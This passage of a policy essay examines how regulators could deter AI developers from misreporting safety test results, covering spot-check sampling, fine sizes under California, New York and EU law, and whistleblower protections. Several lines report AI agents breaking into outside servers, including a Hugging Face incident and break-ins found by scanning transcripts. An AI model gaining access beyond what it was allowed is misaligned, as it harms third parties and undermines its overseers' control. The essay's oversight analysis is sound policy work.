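The outside team would also need a complete list of internal models. The sampling formula counts only the results on the developer's list, so a model missing from that list could not be selected. Computing records could reveal a large training run that matches no listed model. This would require much deeper access than most outside testers have today, and a company could reasonably ask for stricter security than it would for a model already on sale.

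### Does a lottery suit catastrophic risks?

With a lottery, some false results will get through, and the risk of exposure is meant to keep most reports honest. This is reasonable for factory pollution, where one undetected false reading usually does limited harm and another check may catch the plant next year. It is much harder to accept for a test of whether a model could help someone cause an epidemic. In the 50-test example, a false result on that test would have an 80% chance of not being selected for a check, and exposing it a year later might be too late.

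Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 runs, reading 1,000 random transcripts gives about a 10% chance of seeing it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 transcripts. Searching for warning signs is far more efficient. Anthropic found four serious break-ins among hundreds of millions of transcripts by scanning for signs of internet access, and a random sample of a few thousand would almost certainly have missed them all.

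The outside team should therefore rerun the most important tests before every release and use the lottery only for the others. Suppose five of the 50 tests decide whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe. For the same $920,000, the team could rerun all five, draw five of the remaining 45 by lottery and choose three more itself. The team would then be certain to recheck any false result on the five critical tests. But if just one of the other 45 results were false, the lottery would select it only 11% of the time, down from 20%. Drawing nine tests instead of five would restore the 20% for another $160,000, which seems small compared with the cost of developing the model.

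## What penalties would deter misreporting?

A spot check that exposes a false safety result will deter further false reports only if the developer loses something when caught. How large that loss must be depends on what the developer gains from lying and how likely it is to get caught.

The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning for crime in general in 1968. He argued that economists can explain offenders without a special theory of their psychology, because offenders weigh costs and benefits much as other people do. On that assumption, lying doesn't pay when

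*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the liar pays a penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty and *G* is the gain from lying.

Suppose a model fails a safety test and fixing the problem would delay its release by ten weeks. If each week of delay costs the developer $10 million in lost sales, falsely reporting a pass gains it $100 million. A $1 million fine can't deter that report even if detection is certain, because the developer still gains $99 million. A $900 million fine deters it if the chance of detection exceeds about 11% (100 ÷ 900).

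The chance of a penalty is lower than the chance of a check. Suppose outsiders recheck a random 20% of results, and a recheck exposes a false result 70% of the time. Suppose also that investigators can prove deceit in half of those cases, and the regulator imposes the fine in 80% of the provable cases. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of penalty, *p*, of 5.6%, so the fine would have to exceed about $1.8 billion.

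The condition also assumes that the developer keeps its gain after getting caught. If a regulator could take the gain back, for example by making the developer hand over its profits from the early release, the condition would become *p* × (*F* + *G*) > *G*. That hardly changes the result for the $900 million fine, which would then deter misreporting at a 10% chance of a penalty. The $1 million fine would also deter it, but only if that chance were above 99%.

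### What the current laws threaten

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) caps fines at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*), and it gives private citizens no right to sue. The EU caps fines at 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*).

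The table applies these limits to the $100 million lie, treating a euro as a dollar for simplicity.

| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of a penalty needed to deter the lie |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU, turnover of $1 billion | $30 million | Even certainty is not enough |
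| EU, turnover of $30 billion | $900 million | 11% |
| EU, turnover of $400 billion | $12 billion | 0.8% |

Both states had considered larger fines. An analysis from the California Legislature shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million. New York cut its limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even these larger fines would not have deterred the lie in the example.

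California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer. It capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and then $300 million. A $300 million penalty would deter the lie if the chance of incurring it were above 33%.

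The size of a penalty under SB 53 could depend heavily on how a California court counts violations, because the law doesn't specify whether a system card with 20 false figures is one violation or 20. But even if detection were certain, the state would have to prove more than 100 violations for the penalties to exceed a $100 million gain.

Both state laws also have a gap for smaller companies. California bans every frontier developer from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but fines only those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's fines for false statements have the same restriction. A start-up with a very capable model and little revenue could therefore break the ban without risking a fine under either law.

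A company caught misreporting loses more than the fine. Customers may leave, staff may resign and politicians may demand stricter rules. A successful case by California's attorney general could therefore hurt a company far more than a $1 million fine alone would. But these losses are hard to predict, and a company with no close rival may lose few customers.

The EU's fines could deter a large developer, but the figures in the table are maximums. The European Commission must keep fines proportionate and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them. A tenth of the maximum would be $90 million for the $30 billion company, less than the gain. The Commission could fine AI developers only from August 2026, so nobody yet knows how close to the maximum its fines will be.

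Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company for giving it incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access to a model that it wants to evaluate. It doesn't have to prove intent, because negligence is enough. However, a false claim in a public system card would lead to a fine only if it also broke one of the act's duties.

### What Volkswagen paid

Volkswagen said in March 2020 that its emissions scandal had cost it €31.3 billion. Its gain from cheating is harder to estimate. If equipment that kept the cars clean on the road would have cost €300 for each of 11 million cars, the company saved €3.3 billion. Cheating would then have lost money on average if the chance of paying the full €31.3 billion was above about 11%. If cheating also brought in extra sales, and the total gain was €1,000 per car, the threshold rises to 35%.

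Volkswagen's managers couldn't have known that the penalty would be so large, so they may not have misjudged the odds as badly as this suggests. Volkswagen had settled the EPA's 1973 accusation for $120,000, and in 1998 seven makers of truck engines paid $83.4 million in civil penalties over defeat devices. A manager who looked at those cases when Volkswagen was designing its software in the mid-2000s would have expected a far smaller penalty than the company eventually paid. A large fine can deter only people who expect it, so the first big penalty for AI misreporting will probably do more to deter other companies than the company that pays it.

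Government penalties were also a small part of the total. Volkswagen's American criminal fine and its civil penalty for breaking clean-air law came to about $4.3 billion, roughly an eighth of the €31.3 billion. Much of the rest went to buying back or repairing cars and compensating their owners. Those owners could show that their cars were not what the company had promised. The people at risk from a dangerous AI model may have bought nothing from its developer, and they would find it much harder to prove a loss before a disaster.

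### Where Gujarat's penalties fell

Gujarat's pollution regulator provides some evidence on how companies respond to the penalties they can expect. Duflo and colleagues linked 8,627 of its inspections to 4,269 later actions, which ranged in severity from warning letters to closure notices and orders to cut off a plant's electricity.

Plants that exceeded a limit by less than 50% received one of the two harshest actions in under 10% of cases. The share was below 40% for plants at two to five times the limit and over 70% for plants above ten times the limit. Plants just over the limit therefore had little to fear from an accurate report, and only the dirtiest plants cleaned up when the new audit system made reports more honest.

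Fear of the regulator is a plausible explanation for the match between penalties and clean-up, especially because the audits gave the regulator new information about each plant but no new powers. The match doesn't prove that penalties caused the clean-up, though, because the dirtiest plants also had the most pollution to remove, and perhaps the cheapest ways to remove it.

Penalties for false safety results should depend much more on what the developer gained and the danger it hid than on the size of the numerical error. A developer whose model scores 61 against a safety limit of 60 needs to change the result by only two points to report a pass, and it gains the same ten weeks as a developer that changes 80 to 59. Gujarat's scale would therefore suit misreporting badly, though it makes some sense for pollution, where a plant at ten times the limit does more damage than one slightly above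 it.

### Are larger fines better than more checks?

In Becker's condition, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling *p*, the chance of paying it. Inspections cost money, while fines raise revenue, so the cheapest policy appears to be very large fines and very few inspections. If *p* is 1%, a fine of just over $10 billion would deter the lie worth $100 million.

The evidence offers little support for relying on the size of penalties alone. University of Michigan Population Studies Center's *Mueller-Smith’s work contradicts Becker’s theory* (2015) describes research by Michael Mueller-Smith, who found that long prison sentences often turned inmates into career criminals. This is weak evidence about companies, which don't go to prison. Research by Baris and colleagues is more relevant because they studied firms that game a regulator's checks. They found that better inspections deter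 more than larger fines.

Checks without consequences also achieve little. In Surat, plants with continuous sensors did not clearly pollute less, and the regulator hardly penalised them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. A better-paid buyer loses more if fired for corruption, but this deters corruption only if someone might notice it.

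None of these studies compares larger fines with more checks for companies that report their own test results. Still, it's fairly clear that California needs a larger maximum fine and that the EU would gain more from better detection. California's current maximum is too small to deter a lucrative lie however often anyone checks, while the EU's is already large for the biggest companies. New York's law makes large developers share the operating costs of the new AI office, and that money could pay for more investigators.

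### Lighter treatment for companies that confess

A company may discover that its staff filed a false result months earlier. If confessing brings the full fine, its managers have a strong reason to keep quiet. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show two advantages of reducing the penalty for companies that confess. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to detect the offence, and the company faces a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

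If the full fine is $900 million and the chance of paying it is 20%, staying silent costs a company $180 million on average. If it could confess and pay $170 million, it would do better by confessing. It would still lose money overall, because $170 million is more than the $100 million it gained by misreporting.

A more generous offer could encourage misreporting. If the reduced fine were $50 million, a developer could release its model based on a false result, confess ten weeks later and keep half of the gain. The reduced fine should therefore exceed the gain and be available only until investigators start looking into the result. A regulator has little reason to fine a company at all if it finds and promptly corrects an honest mistake.

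Neither California nor New York sets a lower fine for companies that confess, and their maximum fines are too low for a discount to matter much. If a company that stays silent has a 20% chance of a $1 million fine, it would pay $200,000 on average. Even waiving the whole fine would be worth less to a large developer than avoiding the bad publicity of a confession.

### Penalties for auditors

An auditor that helps a developer hide a bad result should risk losing its accreditation. Suppose an audit firm expects to make $2 million a year in profit from its accreditation for the next ten years, or $20 million in total. If a false report carries a 20% chance of losing that accreditation, the firm's expected loss is $4 million. That should be enough to discourage laziness or a favour to a friendly client, because the firm gains far less than $4 million from either.

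A developer with $100 million at stake could bribe its auditing firm with $5 million and still gain $95 million if nobody found out. A regulator therefore also needs criminal penalties for bribery, and separate teams to recheck auditors' work so that the developer would have to corrupt two organisations.

Banning an audit firm can also hurt companies that did nothing wrong. In Gujarat, when the regulator found an auditor's reports inaccurate, it could void the same auditor's reports on other plants. If an AI regulator did this to a firm that audited three developers, two of them might need new audits because the firm's report on the third was inaccurate. With so few qualified firms, officials might hesitate to use the power.

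Smaller penalties are easier to use often. Gujarat tied auditors' pay to their accuracy, which may have helped, but it did so by ranking them, so the least accurate quarter lost money even if every auditor was honest. AI auditors should lose pay for missing a fixed standard of accuracy. For more serious failures, a regulator could bar the lead auditor and let the rest of the firm keep working.

### Making executives sign

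Shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine, while the managers who approved a false report may already have collected bonuses for releasing the model on time. Neither California's law nor New York's sets a fine for those managers.

Since the Enron scandal, the chief executives and finance chiefs of publicly traded American companies have had to personally certify each quarterly and annual financial report. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 10 years, or 20 if the offence was wilful. Certifying also makes it harder for executives to claim ignorance, which gives them a reason to question the staff who prepared the figures.

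A similar certificate for a system card would work best if it covered facts. An executive could certify that the card lists every test in the company's plan, that staff tested the version the company is releasing, and that nobody left out a worse result. Certifying that the model is "safe" would be much less useful, because it would be hard to prove in court that the executive didn't believe it.

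Certification doesn't guarantee a conviction. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the rule. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud. In the Volkswagen case, American courts imprisoned an engineer and a mid-level manager. If no top executive has to sign by name, the people who ran the tests may take the blame.

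### When the developer's shares are publicly traded

Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press. If news of a false safety report reduced that value by 1%, shareholders would lose about $17.5 billion, or 17,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation. Senior staff who own shares would bear some of that loss.

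Securities law also gives more people a reason to investigate. American law bans false statements that would mislead a reasonable investor about something important, and investors can sue for their losses. They normally have to prove that the company made the false statement knowingly or recklessly and that it caused their loss. They don't have to prove that the company knew if the statement was in documents filed to sell shares to the public. The ban on fraud covers private companies' shares too, but public trading creates far more potential plaintiffs and a daily price for calculating their losses.

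Liability under securities law could be the strongest financial deterrent that Anthropic now faces in the United States. Google's parent company and Meta already faced it. But securities law protects investors, whose interests can differ from the public's. A false result about biological weapons might not affect the share price for years, if it ever came to light, and investors might even have profited from the model's early release. Companies can also reduce their legal risk by publishing vaguer statements, which would make system cards less useful to readers.

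### Whistleblowers

Employees can expose lies that a repeat test would miss, because they may know about deleted runs, discarded versions or instructions from a manager. Suppose ten employees know that a result is false and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance, the chance of at least one report falls to about 22%. If employee reports were the only way to catch the lie, the fine needed to deter a company that would gain $100 million from it would rise from about $250 million to $450 million.

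California's law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, such as a materially false statement in a system card. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it.

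These protections cover only reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem. They don't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Employees in other jobs can still use the state's general whistleblower law.

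On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

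The researchers dispute this and say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers' letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

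Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not publicly identified the information or the policy. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigation. ABC News gives no indication that the dispute was about a falsified test result. But the dispute could make falsified results harder to find if OpenAI's remaining staff now think they could be fired for speaking frankly to an outside evaluator.

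*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that the dismissals show AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, because METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, though it could investigate only because OpenAI had invited it. Twenty House Democrats later asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and to keep a model paused until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

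California's law might not have helped the three researchers even if their account is right. Their jobs may well have qualified them for protection, and any concerns they raised with managers might have been covered too. But the law doesn't specifically protect what an employee tells METR. Extending protection to disclosures made to accredited auditors and spot-check teams would fix this, and those organisations could agree to keep dangerous details secret.

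Paying whistleblowers might also help. The SEC, which enforces American securities law, pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The same share of California's maximum fine would be at most $300,000, which is poor compensation for a researcher who may never work at a leading AI company again. If whistleblowers received a share of the fine, a larger fine would therefore increase *p* as well as *F*.

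### Punishing honest mistakes

With the ten-point tolerance band in the earlier example, an honest developer had a 56% chance of at least one false alarm in ten rechecks. If every alarm led to a $900 million fine, an honest developer would face almost as much risk as one that lied.

Laws differ on which false statements they punish. California exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, whereas the EU can fine companies for negligence as well as deceit. Deceit is difficult to prove, so a rule that punishes only deceit makes a penalty less likely. In the first example, removing the need to prove deceit would double *p* from 5.6% to 11%.

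A regulator could reserve the largest fines for deceit and set smaller ones for carelessness, such as testing the wrong version of a model because nobody checked. Investigators would need the logs and internal messages to tell the two apart. A developer that destroys its logs after learning of an investigation should face the same penalty as one that lied, because otherwise it could pass off deceit as carelessness by deleting the evidence.

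### Penalties too harsh to use

James Andreoni, another economist, asked why most countries don't follow Becker's logic and set the maximum penalty for every crime. One answer is that courts are less likely to impose larger penalties, because judges and juries want stronger proof when more is at stake. If raising a fine from $900 million to $9 billion made courts so cautious that *p* fell from 12% to 1%, the average penalty would drop from $108 million to $90 million, which is too little to deter the $100 million lie.

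Officials may also avoid severe penalties because they need the company. In 2005, American prosecutors let KPMG pay $456 million over illegal tax shelters without putting the firm on trial. Arthur Andersen had collapsed three years earlier, and many observers thought the government feared losing another of the few firms able to audit the largest companies. A government whose armed forces and hospitals relied on a developer's models would be in a similar position. If the developer knew the government would never ban its models, a fine the government was willing to impose would deter misreporting more than the threat of a ban.

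### Testing less

A developer can also avoid reporting a bad result by never running the test. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to file an audit could officially lose its water and electricity, yet about 30% of plants filed nothing. Duflo and colleagues found that pollution fell less among plants that did file, which suggests that some of the dirtiest plants under the old system had not filed. They blame the way the regulator set its penalties.

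California can fine AI developers for not following their own safety frameworks, which gives them an incentive to promise fewer tests. A company that promises fewer tests has fewer promises to break and fewer results to report. Harsher penalties for false reports would strengthen this incentive unless the law also required a minimum set of tests.

Suppose a developer believes that a more thorough biology test has a 30% chance of revealing a danger that would delay its release by ten weeks. Running the test would cost it an average of $30 million in lost sales, even if the law never punishes an honest bad result. To enforce a requirement to run the test, a regulator would have to make skipping it cost more than that. A missing test is much easier to notice than a false result. If the regulator knows which tests to expect, *p* is close to 100%, and a fine slightly above $30 million would be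 enough.
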